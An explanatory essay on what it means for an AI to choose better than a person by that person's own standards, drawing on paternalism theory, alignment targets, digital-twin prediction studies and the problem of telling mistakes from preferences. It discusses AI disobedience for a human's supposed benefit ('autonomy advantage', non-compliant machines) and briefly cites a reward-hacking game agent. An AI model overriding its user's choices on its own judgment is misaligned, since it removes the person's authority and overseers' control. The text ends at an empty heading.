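# What it means for an AI to choose better than a person by their own lights

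## What is being compared when an AI is said to choose better

An AI chooses better than a person by that person's own lights when the option it would pick for them scores higher, on their own standard, than the one they would pick for themselves. The choice might be about a job offer or a medical treatment. This comparison now matters in practice because AI companies want their models to understand more than the literal request. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026 with a new version of the company's public rules for model behavior, calls for models that understand human intentions and values and can use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Such a model may sometimes favor an option that its user was about to reject, and the question of which option is better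 can't be answered until someone specifies the standard.

### The cost of human authority

The comparison needs a person, a set of options open to them, the option the person would choose (h, for human), the option the AI would choose for them (a), and a benchmark (B), which is the standard that scores the two choices as better or worse. Human authority is the arrangement in which the person's own choice takes effect, whatever an AI advises. Its cost is

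E[B(a)] − E[B(h)]

Here B(a) is the score of the AI's choice and B(h) is the score of the person's. E stands for expected value, the average over everything that might follow from the choice, weighted by probability. The formula compares averages instead of actual results because results can depend on events nobody could have predicted, such as an employer going bankrupt a month after hiring someone. When the difference is positive, the person can expect a lower score on that benchmark by deciding themselves than by letting the AI decide. The difference is zero when both would choose the same option, and negative when the person would do better than the AI.

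Averaging requires a benchmark that assigns numbers to outcomes. A benchmark that only ranks them can show which of two certain outcomes is better, but not how large a risk of the worse one is worth taking. Different benchmarks also use different units, so a loss in dollars and a loss in points of life satisfaction can't be added into one total, and any loss from human authority has to be stated on a particular benchmark.

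*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) defines a similar quantity. It models a human who gives orders and a robot that can follow them or do something else. The human knows what she values but sometimes orders the wrong thing, and the robot has to infer her values from her orders. The robot's "autonomy advantage" is the extra reward it can expect over doing what she ordered. The paper proves that the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it behaves like the obedient one only if the human never errs. In the long run, its advantage is larger when the human is less reliable.

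These theorems assume that the robot has a correct picture of what the human could care about. When Milli and colleagues removed some relevant features from that picture, the robot disobeyed more often than it should have, and it could do worse than if it had followed orders. The model also assumes that the human and robot share a single reward. That seems to be the more important limit on applying the result to real people, because the modelers decided in advance what would count as a better choice, which is often in dispute with real people.

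### Ana's two jobs

An invented case makes the dispute concrete. Ana has two job offers. Job A is near her family and pays modestly. Job B is demanding and pays better. Ana leans toward job A, and an AI assistant that knows her well would pick job B. In the formula, then, h is job A and a is job B. (The B of the formula is the benchmark and has nothing to do with job B.)

Four benchmarks are in common use, and each turns the comparison into a different question about her:

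- Predicted choice scores an AI by whether it picks what the person would have picked. The question is whether the assistant can tell which contract Ana would sign.
- Reported satisfaction scores a choice by what the person says about it afterward. The question is how Ana will speak of her job once she has worked in it for a while.
- Idealized preferences are what the person would want under improved conditions, such as full information and clear thinking. The question is which job Ana would want if she knew what the hours at job B are really like, and how much she would in fact see of her family from job A.
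- A welfare measure is an index of how well someone's life goes, in terms such as health, money, mood or life satisfaction. The question is which job would leave Ana higher on the index, and it is possible to answer it without asking her what she prefers.

An assistant could predict perfectly whether Ana will sign and still not know whether she will be glad of her decision a year later. She might be glad of it and still be in worse health. Whether human authority leads to a worse result can therefore depend on the benchmark, even when the same two choices are compared.

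### What "by their own lights" adds to "better"

The phrase "by their own lights" has been used in the debate over nudges. In a nudge, an institution presents options in a way that steers people toward some of them while leaving the rest open. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein says that when only the chooser's own life is at stake, the aim of a nudge is to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2016), in *As Judged by Themselves*, uses "by their own lights" for the same test and applies it by looking to people's own tastes and values. He finds the test fairly straightforward in most real cases, though he grants that it raises practical and conceptual concerns.

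An AI's choice is better by Ana's own lights only if the standard for judging it comes from her and she can recognize it as hers. Neither condition is enough alone. An assistant could study years of her clicks and conclude that she really pursues distraction. That standard comes from her behavior, but Ana might well disown it. An adviser could spend a month persuading her that prestige matters most. She would then recognize prestige as her standard, even though it came from the adviser.

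Predicted choice and reported satisfaction start from something Ana does or says. Idealized preferences also start from her, but someone has to decide what counts as an improved condition, and with enough improvement, the idealized Ana could have wishes that the actual Ana finds foreign. A welfare measure qualifies only if it reflects what she cares about. A choice that raises her score on an excellent index of income and blood pressure may be better for her without being better by her own lights.

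An assistant that chooses by Ana's own lights differs from a guardian who applies his own standard, even when both make the same choice. Suppose an uncle with power over Ana's affairs accepts job B on her behalf because he believes people should earn as much as they can. The assistant also chooses job B, but it reasons from Ana's aims.

The uncle is acting paternalistically. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) gives three conditions for paternalism: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without the other's consent, and does so only because they believe it will improve the other's welfare or promote their interests, values or good. Because the third condition includes values, the assistant would also be acting paternalistically if it accepted job B for Ana without asking, purely to serve what she herself values.

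It does change the kind of paternalism. In Dworkin's terminology, a weak paternalist thinks it is legitimate to interfere with the means people choose when those means are likely to defeat their own ends, as when the law makes someone who prefers safety to convenience wear a seatbelt. A strong paternalist thinks people's ends can also be mistaken, and would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he prefers the wind in his hair to safety. An assistant that overrode Ana by her own lights would be a weak paternalist, while the uncle is a strong one.

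Other definitions of paternalism draw the boundary a little differently. In *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, Cholbi describes a family of views on which the wrong lies in substituting one's own, presumably superior, judgment about what ends another person should pursue or how they should pursue them. Both the assistant and the uncle would be paternalistic on these views. The definition in *Internal and External Paternalism* also covers interference that is merely indifferent to the person's values, so it would include an uncle who never wondered what Ana values.

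### Six things an AI could align with

The four benchmarks overlap with a list of six possible targets for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want or ought to want. Gabriel (2020) set out the list in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, roughly as a sequence, with each target meant to fix a fault in the one before it.

An AI that follows instructions can take them too literally, giving people exactly what they asked for, as happened to King Midas. In the computer game CoastRunners, an agent rewarded in training for a high score circled endlessly collecting points and never finished the race. Following expressed intentions, meaning what the person intends by the words, avoids this problem, but people can form intentions from bad information or bad reasoning. Revealed preferences, which an observer infers from behavior by assuming that people choose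 what they prefer, give the AI plenty of data. But any stretch of behavior fits many different sets of aims, and it gives little guidance for situations people rarely meet, such as emergencies. People also choose things that harm them, and people who have had little may stop wanting more. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which discusses the same options, reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not sufficient.

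Informed preferences are what the person would want if rational and informed. They remove many errors, but nobody can observe them, so the AI has to apply a corrective filter to the preferences it sees. Gabriel adds, following David Hume, that a fully informed and instrumentally rational person can still want something self-destructive. Interest or well-being, which he describes as what is best for the person "objectively speaking", deals with self-harm directly. He thinks people disagree relatively little about its core elements, which include health, shelter and social relationships. But theft can be in a person's interest, so the last target is values, meaning what the AI morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it.

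| Target | What the AI does | Nearest benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | None |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means by the instruction | None |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behavior shows they prefer | Predicted choice |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Idealized preferences |
| Interest or well-being | What is best for the person, objectively speaking | Welfare measure |
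| Values | What it morally ought to do | None |

The table has gaps for instructions and intentions because they belong with human authority. If Ana tells the assistant to accept job A and it does, that shows who was in charge, but not how good the choice was. The table also has a gap for values because, in this moral sense, they include the claims of other people, animals and the natural world, whereas Ana's case concerns what is better for Ana. This definition of values is also loose. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that it is hard to put into practice and proposes a narrower one, in which values are the criteria people use in choosing, except those that only serve some further end. Values of that kind would be close to idealized preferences.

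Reported satisfaction has no row, probably because the list consists of things an AI could aim at before it acts, and people report satisfaction only afterward. The AI can aim only at a forecast of that report.

Even revealed preferences and predicted choice do not match exactly. Predicted choice requires only that the AI name the option Ana would take. Saying that her choice reveals a preference is a further claim, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives a reason to be careful about it. On that account, people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons. Preferences are therefore informative about those things and can serve as a proxy for them, but are not themselves what an AI should align with. If so, an assistant that matches Ana's choice has matched evidence about what she values.

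### Scoring higher, deciding and giving advice

Suppose the assistant's choice about Ana's job scored higher than her own on a benchmark she accepts. It would not follow that the assistant should take the job for her. John Stuart Mill rejected that inference for society's power over its members. Pomona College's course handout *Paternalism* (2012) quotes him: "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Another premise is needed to show that a higher score gives the assistant a right to decide. A consequentialist, who asks whether an act does more good than harm, may supply that premise, but a Kantian, who holds that one must always respect the rational agency of others, will reject it.

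Some of the technical work skips this step. In Milli and colleagues' model, obedience matters only for the reward it brings, so a robot that reliably scores higher by disobeying has no reason to obey. They recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now, because a robot's model of its owner is probably wrong, not because the owner has a claim to decide. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, address authority directly, asking whether a machine should ever refuse what a human wants or expressly orders. They think that a machine that always complies may be unsafe, but also that machines make mistakes, so operators should sometimes refuse to accept non-compliance.

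In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, the essayist Jack Despain Zhou (2026) objects to a proposal, which he attributes to the writer Scott Alexander, that people who had a superintelligence of godlike intelligence and benevolence should ask it to arrange the universe as it sees fit. The proposal assumes from the outset that the AI would score higher, so anyone who accepts its terms and still objects is objecting to who decides.

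Whether Ana should hear the assistant out is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that giving people information and good arguments normally counts as the opposite of paternalism. Two AI companies have written similar rules for their models. OpenAI's revised Model Spec, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgment and risks paternalism. The model may raise consequences the user has overlooked, but it may not treat its forecast of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that if a user wants a bug fixed in a way that its model Claude thinks unwise, Claude can voice its concern and should then try to fix it the user's way. Both documents describe how the companies want their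 models to behave, but they don't show that the models comply.

An AI that would choose worse than a person can still give useful advice. The assistant might misjudge how much Ana needs her family nearby and still be right that job B's contract includes weekend work. Advice can also change the choices being compared. If the assistant convinces Ana to choose job B, her choice h becomes the same as the assistant's, and the cost of human authority falls to zero on every benchmark, though no one has overruled her. The cost would also be zero if the assistant had convinced her by deceit.

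## Predicted choice: matching what the person would pick

Predicted choice gives an AI one point for naming the option the person picks and zero for naming any other. If Ana takes job A and the AI would have taken job B, the AI scores zero. Ana always scores one point, because the right answer is defined as whatever she picks.

That settles the sign of the cost of human authority before anyone runs an experiment. B(h) is always 1, and the expected value of B(a) is the AI's match rate, the share of the person's choices that it predicts correctly. The cost is therefore

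match rate − 1

By this measure, the gain from letting an AI choose instead of the person is zero if the AI predicts the person's choices perfectly and negative otherwise. If an AI matches 74% of someone's choices, the gain is −26 points, and a more intelligent AI could at best raise it to zero.

An AI that only matches the person's choice can still be useful because it saves effort. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, describe a traveler who asks an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and may end up with an extremely long layover. An agent that could predict the traveler's own pick would avoid that flight and save the traveler an evening of comparing fares. The benchmark doesn't measure the time saved, so counting it requires a second benchmark. Matching is also useful when the person can't choose at all, which is why researchers have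 worked on ways to predict patients' wishes.

### When people choose differently from one day to the next

People who face the same choice again often choose differently. Suppose Ana's canteen serves the same two dishes every day, and she picks dish X 80% of the time and dish Y 20% of the time, regardless of what she ate the day before. On any two days, the chance that she picks X both times is 0.8², or 64%, and the chance that she picks Y both times is 0.2², or 4%. She therefore repeats her earlier choice 68% of the time, while an AI that predicts X every day matches her choice 80% of the time.

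For someone who picks their usual option with probability p, the AI's advantage over the earlier choice is

p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive whenever p is between one half and one. It is zero for someone who never varies and for someone who picks at random, and it peaks at 12.5 points when p is 75%. The AI gains by leaving out the day-to-day variation. If it imitated that variation by predicting X at random on four days out of five, it would match only 68% of her choices.

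The AI is the better predictor here, but that doesn't make it the better chooser. The figure of 68% describes how well Monday's lunch forecasts Tuesday's, and Ana was not making a forecast on Monday. She was having lunch. The same habits and the same AI give three different results, depending on what counts as the right answer:

| Right answer | Ana's choice | AI that always picks X | Cost of human authority |
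|---|---|---|---|
| What Ana picks this time | 100% | 80% | −20 points |
| What Ana picks on another day | 68% | 80% | +12 points |
| The dish Ana picks most often | 80% | 100% | +20 points |

Only the top row is predicted choice. In the bottom row, every lunch of dish Y counts as an error. That would be fair if Ana picks Y when she is distracted and misreads the menu, but not if she likes a change once a week. Her record of lunches could look the same either way. An AI that only copies her has no mistake model, meaning an account of which of her choices fail to serve her own aims, so someone has to add one before the AI's choice can be called better.

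### Why test-retest consistency is not a ceiling

Researchers who build AI copies of people often compare a copy's accuracy with test-retest consistency, which is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes the usual calculation, using copies that Park and colleagues built from interviews. They divided each copy's accuracy by the person's consistency over two weeks, so a score of 1.0 means the copy matches the person's answers as well as the person's earlier answers do. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, copies built from interviews alone scored 0.83, and copies that had only demographic facts scored 0.74. The interview-based copies scored 0.66 on economic games.

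A score can exceed 1.0. An AI that always predicts X would score 0.80/0.68, or about 1.18, on Ana's lunches. This is possible because her earlier choice is a noisy predictor of her later one, and a predictor without that noise can be more accurate.

A predictor can also correlate with a person's answers more strongly than the person's answers correlate with each other on a retest. In classical test theory, each answer is a stable "true score" plus random error, and reliability is the correlation between two measurements of the same true score. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of how people and image models rate the authenticity of pictures, uses the standard result that the observed score correlates with the true score at the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.64, a predictor that knew the true score exactly would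 reach 0.80. If the predictor is noisy too, the ceiling is roughly the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The person's test-retest consistency of 0.64 is therefore the limit only for a predictor that is as noisy as the person.

Consistency can mislead for other reasons. People who remember their first answer may repeat it without being any surer of what they want, which makes them look more predictable than they are. People who change their minds between the two tests look noisy when they aren't.

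### Models that outperform the judge they copy

Psychologists found decades ago that a simple model of an expert can do better than the expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how psychotic each profile looked. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the ratings from the 11 scores in the profile, without using the diagnoses. For 86% of the psychologists, the formula agreed with the diagnoses more closely than they did, but the typical gain was small. The average correlation with the diagnosis rose from 0.28 to 0.31. When Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they still did better than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

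He also worked out when this should happen. The model's correlation with the truth minus the judge's is

G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₛ is how well a linear formula predicts the judge's ratings, and Rₑ is how well another predicts the diagnoses. G is the correlation between the two formulas' outputs, and C is the correlation between what each leaves unexplained. The left-hand term is the gain from removing the judge's inconsistency, caused by things like boredom and fatigue. The right-hand term is the loss from leaving out real patterns that the judge sees and a linear formula misses. In the full sample, the gain was about 0.07 and the loss a little under 0.05.

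Another of his results supports the noise explanation. When he averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, while a model of that average correlated only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, so modeling could not reduce it much further.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) gives good reason to doubt that a model of an expert distills the expert's wisdom. He compared models of judges with formulas whose weights he and a colleague had drawn at random, fixing only the direction in which each factor counted. In one of the five studies he reviews, graduate students predicted other students' grades. Their predictions correlated 0.33 with the actual grades, compared with 0.50 for the models of them, 0.51 for random weights and 0.60 for equal weights. Over the five studies, random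 weights did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights beat the models in every one. Most of the benefit seems to come from consistently adding up sensible factors, and little from the judge's particular way of weighing them.

Both authors scored judge and model against something outside the judge: a diagnosis, a grade, a later rating by faculty, or a value that the experimenters had assigned. Predicted choice uses the person's own choices as the standard. If Goldberg had scored everyone by the psychologists' own ratings, each psychologist would have scored perfectly and each model would have scored lower. So the finding can't show that an AI copy of Ana would choose her job better than she would, because there is no recorded correct answer to her decision. Someone could supply an outside criterion, such as her income in five years, but they would then be using a welfare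 measure.

### Choices between lotteries

Ellis and Huang ran the most direct recent test of predicted choice. They recruited American adults online between February and April 2026 and analyzed data from 267, after excluding people who wrote useless instructions or pasted text into them. In the first part, each subject chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions telling an AI how to choose for them. In the second part, the subject chose between 13 new but similar pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to grade the AI. Money was at stake throughout, since a subject's bonus could depend on a lottery that they or an AI had picked.

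The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in two versions. One received the subject's 13 earlier choices and matched 74% of the later ones. The other received the written instructions and matched 71%, a small but statistically significant difference. With no information about the subject, Claude matched 65%. A standard economic model, which estimated each person's attitude to risk from the same 13 choices, matched 75%, so Claude had no advantage over a much simpler method.

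Two earlier choices, if they came from the more informative kinds of question, were as useful as the written instructions. The problem seems to be what people wrote. When Claude wrote the instructions after seeing a subject's choices, an agent that followed them matched 73%. Claude's instructions were also more than six times as long and referred to expected value, while the subjects more often used words like "highest" and "chance".

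Some people were harder to predict than others. Several questions tested for a well-known pattern in which someone prefers a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefers a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with each chance of winning divided by four, so under expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, the preference shouldn't change. Each additional reversal of this general kind was associated with a drop of 4.1 points in the match rate from instructions, but only 2.6 points in the match rate from choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have more complicated preferences that show in their choices but are hard to put into words.

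Subjects also had to say which version of the AI should choose for them. Excluding those for whom the two did equally well, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The problem was wrong expectations rather than carelessness, since 82% picked a version they expected to do at least as well as the other. This suggests that people can't easily tell which AI predicts their choices better, even straight after making those choices, which matters for any plan to let them decide when to delegate.

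In this experiment, the benchmark also required the AI to match the subjects' mistakes. Some of the easy pairs contained a plainly worse lottery, meaning that the other lottery offered at least as good a chance of winning any given sum or more, and a better chance for some sums. If a subject picked the worse lottery by accident, the AI had to pick it too to score a match, even though the subject would presumably have preferred the better one. This can't have affected the results much, because the AI with access to past choices matched 99% of answers to the easy questions. It matched about 70% on the harder questions, where it is much less clear which answers were mistakes. The subjects didn't answer identical questions twice, so nobody knows how much of the missing 26% any predictor could have matched.

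### Digital twins

A digital twin is an AI model that has a lot of information about one person and answers new questions as that person would. The best-known public test comes from Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*. They asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions on their personality, abilities, preferences and background, which took each person almost two and a half hours over several weeks. They then had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, predict the answers to 88 questions held back from it, mostly from classic experiments on biases in judgment. Two weeks later, the participants answered these questions again.

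The twins were 71.7% accurate, while people's own answers on the two occasions agreed at 81.7%. Random guessing was 59.2% accurate, so the twins covered a little over half the distance from guessing to test-retest consistency. Dividing the twins' accuracy by people's consistency gives a more flattering 88%, but random guessing would get 72% by the same measure. The scoring is generous because it gives partial credit on numerical questions, so an answer one step away on a seven-point scale earns 83%. The highest achievable accuracy is also probably above 81.7%. If all the questions were yes-or-no and equally noisy, a consistency of 81.7% would mean that people give their usual answer about 90% of the time, and an ideal predictor would be about 90% accurate.

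Some of the twins' predictions were wrong because the twins chose better than the people they were meant to match. In one task, people guess a series of random outcomes, one of which is more likely than the other. The best strategy is to guess the more likely outcome every time, as the AI in the canteen does. All the twins did this, but only about 30% of the people did. In another task, people decide whether to take a vaccine that carries a 5% risk of death and protects against a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their twins. Toubia and colleagues ask whether twins should count as "improved" humans. By the standard of predicted choice they should not, because a twin that chooses better than its person has predicted that person's choice wrongly.

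### Individual or merely typical

An AI can match many of a person's choices by knowing what most people choose. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested how much the personal information adds. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and compared their answers with those of their twins. They also compared twins that had different amounts of information:

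| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of answers about a person's character and habits improved accuracy by 1.4 points over knowing nothing, and by a statistically insignificant amount over knowing demographic facts such as age, income and politics. The additional information did improve the correlation, which measures whether the twin of someone who answers higher than other people also answers higher than other twins. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only demographic facts might both say 3. Better-informed twins might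 say 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still one point off for each. Even with the additional information, the correlation was weak, at about 0.2, and the twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they were supposed to copy.

Later work on the same participants found similar results. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested six other models and found accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%, about the same as the original. On most single questions, the correlation between people and their twins was below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks it was no better than chance. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, used 12 experiments that compare two groups of people to test whether twins could predict who in each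 group would answer above or below the group's average. The median correlation was 0.028. In an experiment on whether people take more risks when outcomes are described as losses, the twins reproduced the average effect quite well, but their correlation with individual departures from the average was 0.003.

The same problem appears with other participants. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. The posts didn't consistently improve the predictions, and the models often did badly on people with unusually high or low scores, whom a typical answer fits worst. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) used human judges. Five strangers chose AI-written replies at least as often as a person's real ones, but seven of the person's acquaintances preferred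 the real replies. With so few judges this is only suggestive, but it fits the other evidence that a model can sound like a plausible person without sounding like the particular person it is copying.

Better models may well predict choices more accurately. Di Cursi and colleagues used old ones, such as GPT-4, and in Zhang and Ma's tests DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 known human biases, while the other five models reproduced between 5 and 7. But Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither beat GPT-4.1. The kind of information seems to matter at least as much as the model. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, 13 choices between lotteries raised the match rate on similar lotteries by 9 points, far more than 500 assorted answers did for assorted new questions. An assistant that has watched Ana choose many jobs might predict her next one fairly well. Most people choose only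 a few jobs in their lives, though, so the assistant will usually have to rely on other kinds of evidence.

### When an AI makes many choices in a row

A match rate scores choices one at a time, so it can miss what happens to them as a collection. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, studied this in two ways. First, for each of 1,000 American Facebook users, they had GPT-4o choose repeatedly between two pages that the user already followed. They gave a personalized agent a profile of the user and a generic agent no information about the user. The baseline was a random pick from each pair. Both agents leaned toward popular pages, which made the users' collections less distinctive, although the effect was small, and smaller for the personalized agent. But the personalized agent narrowed the range of topics more than the generic one did.

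The users had chosen all of these pages themselves, so neither agent could pick one they would have rejected. The loss came entirely from which of the users' tastes the agents favored.

In the second study, 348 people picked films, books and podcasts from catalogs of 150 items, and agents picked the same number for them. The generic agent's selections were far less distinctive than people's own, but somewhat more varied. The personalized agent's selections were more distinctive than people's own and covered as wide a range of topics, but they were less varied by a second measure. Roughly, a generic agent makes different people's choices more alike, while a personalized agent keeps each person closer to their usual taste. The losses of distinctiveness and variety both grew when the agents chose items one by one, as an assistant normally would, instead of all together.

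The canteen example shows why a better predictor doesn't solve this. If an AI orders for Ana every day and always picks X, then 80% of the time it matches what she would have chosen. That is the highest rate anyone could achieve, but she never eats dish Y again. An AI that kept her usual mix by ordering Y at random one day in five would match only 68% of the time. Training an assistant to maximize its match rate therefore teaches it to remove her variety, unless it can learn what makes her want Y on a particular day.

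## Telling mistakes from preferences

To improve on Ana's choices, an AI has to depart from them somewhere, and it needs a mistake model to decide where. If the AI in the canteen counted every lunch of dish Y as a mistake, its mistake model was very simple.

### Why better prediction isn't enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that the mistake model is the main problem in building an AI that serves people's goals better than they do. His argument has five steps:

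1. People will want AI systems to make some decisions better than the best available human experts.
2. Developers usually improve a model of a person by making its predictions more accurate. A perfectly accurate model does exactly what the person would do, errors included, so accuracy alone leads to imitation.
3. To do better than the person, the AI needs an account of their errors. This tells it which parts of their behavior to discard and, by implication, which parts to keep.
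4. Human errors are not random noise on top of sensible plans. Decisions come out of a tangle of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, which is not what people mean by their goals.
5. Describing all the ways in which people fall short is probably no easier than describing everything they do. Developers also can't train an AI to find the description in the usual way, because predictive accuracy doesn't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part.

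Christiano concludes that telling mistakes from preferences would remain a problem even if the AI had unlimited computing power and a table of what the person would do in every possible situation. He calls this version the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes every practical obstacle, and he thinks it is wide open.

The second and third steps are hard to dispute because they restate why an AI can never choose better than a person when the benchmark is predicted choice. The fifth is more open to dispute because it is a judgment about difficulty. An assistant that only tried to prevent Ana's worst mistakes might need to understand just a few of them. It might also avoid modeling her errors by asking what she would want with full information, although someone would then have to define full information.

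### One choice, three explanations

A mathematical result supports Christiano's pessimism. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong model a person as a goal, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a "planner", which turns the goal into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and errors. An observer sees only the behavior and has to infer both the goal and the planner from it.

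Suppose Ana takes job A, while the assistant would have picked job B. At least three pairs of goal and planner fit her choice:

| What the jobs are worth to Ana | How she chooses | What she does | Cost of human authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A 1, job B 0 | Takes the best option | Takes job A | −1 |
| Job A 0, job B 1 | Takes the worst option | Takes job A | +1 |
| Both 0 | Takes job A whatever she wants | Takes job A | 0 |

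The second row has versions that sound less absurd. For example, Ana might care most about her career but lose her nerve whenever a decision involves moving away. In the third row, she might have no preference between jobs and sign whichever contract arrives first. All three explanations predict her choice perfectly, but whether the assistant would have chosen better depends on which one is true.

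Watching a person for longer doesn't reveal which of her choices are mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. They prove that any goal is still compatible with that behavior, because for any goal there is a planner (a way of turning goals into actions) that ignores the goal and produces the same behavior. They also prove that whatever the AI then does, it will fall far short of the best possible result by the standard of some goal it can't rule out. That shortfall is at least half as large as the worst one possible.

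When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong show why this doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation of Ana must contain enough information to reproduce all her behavior, and the three in the table need hardly any more than that. The first, for example, needs only an extra line that gives a value of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. A realistic explanation is longer because it has to include details such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she would pay for wine, and why the effect is larger when she is buying chocolate.

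Simplicity also can't distinguish a realistic explanation from one in which Ana wants the opposite of everything she seems to want and acts against those wants, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs, one on what she wants and one on how she acts on it.

Mindermann and Armstrong prove the result about mirror images, assuming a programming language in which such operations are short, but they only conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex. They support the conjecture by pointing out that judgments of what is rational differ between cultures and individuals, and that people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

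Bernheim (2016) describes the same difficulty in economics. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, he imagines two economists and their daughter, who all agree on a formula that predicts people's choices exactly. In the formula, people choose from the options that score above a threshold on one scale, u, and take the one that scores highest on another, s. The first economist thinks u measures how good an option is and s how noticeable it is, so people take the most noticeable of the acceptable options. The second thinks the reverse, so people take the best of the options they notice. The daughter thinks both scales measure things people want and struggle to reconcile. All three predict the same behavior, but each would give an AI different advice.

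The ambiguity also applies to induced preferences, which are preferences that an adviser has produced. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) gives the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they like the products. The sales figures fit two explanations. The customers may be rational and have acquired a new taste, or they may have the same goals as before and be worse at pursuing them because of the advertisements.

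### Assumptions that work in narrow domains

People can tell one another's mistakes from their preferences, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they couldn't have learned from observing behavior. They call these normative assumptions and give the example of a spelling bee contestant who gets a letter wrong, swears, calls himself an idiot and blushes. An AI can conclude from this that he wanted to spell the word correctly, but only if it assumes that embarrassment is evidence of a missed goal, or something similar.

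This suggests that a few modest assumptions may be enough in practice, despite the theorem. Christiano agrees for narrow domains where people behave fairly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He thinks such assumptions can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

The most common assumption in this field is that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they choose better options more often, but not always. In the standard version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βv), where v is its value to the person and β is how reliably they pursue value. For Ana's two dishes, this gives

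β(v(X) − v(Y)) = ln(P(X)/P(Y))

If she picks dish X 80% of the time and dish Y 20% of the time, the right-hand side is ln 4, or about 1.39. Under the assumption, she therefore prefers dish X, but we can't tell by how much, because a large difference in value with a low β fits the data as well as a small difference with a high β. An AI could tell that choosing dish Y for lunch was a mistake, but not whether the mistake was worth correcting.

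The assumption can also give the wrong answer about which option is better. Suppose Ana sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way, and gives in four times out of five. The same calculation would lead the AI to conclude that she prefers donuts. Watching her for longer would only make it more confident, because more observations average out random mistakes but not a systematic weakness.

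Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman tried to allow for weaknesses of this kind. In their simulations, agents walk around a small grid with vegetarian cafés, donut stores and noodle shops, and a program infers both what they like and how they plan. Some agents plan consistently, some give in to nearby temptations without expecting to, and others foresee the temptation and plan around it. Some agents of each type know which restaurants are open, and others are unsure.

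Armstrong and Mindermann grant that the program performs decently, but point out that it considers only these six types of planner, none of them anti-rational. Even then, some of its conclusions take the form "either the agent is very noisy or it is naive about temptation". So the reply succeeds where nearly everyone would accept the assumptions. A driver on the way to the airport wants to arrive, so a wrong turn is a mistake. In Ana's choice of job, the assistant would have to assume either that her attachment to her family is a goal or that it is a weakness.

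### Ranking only what people never reverse

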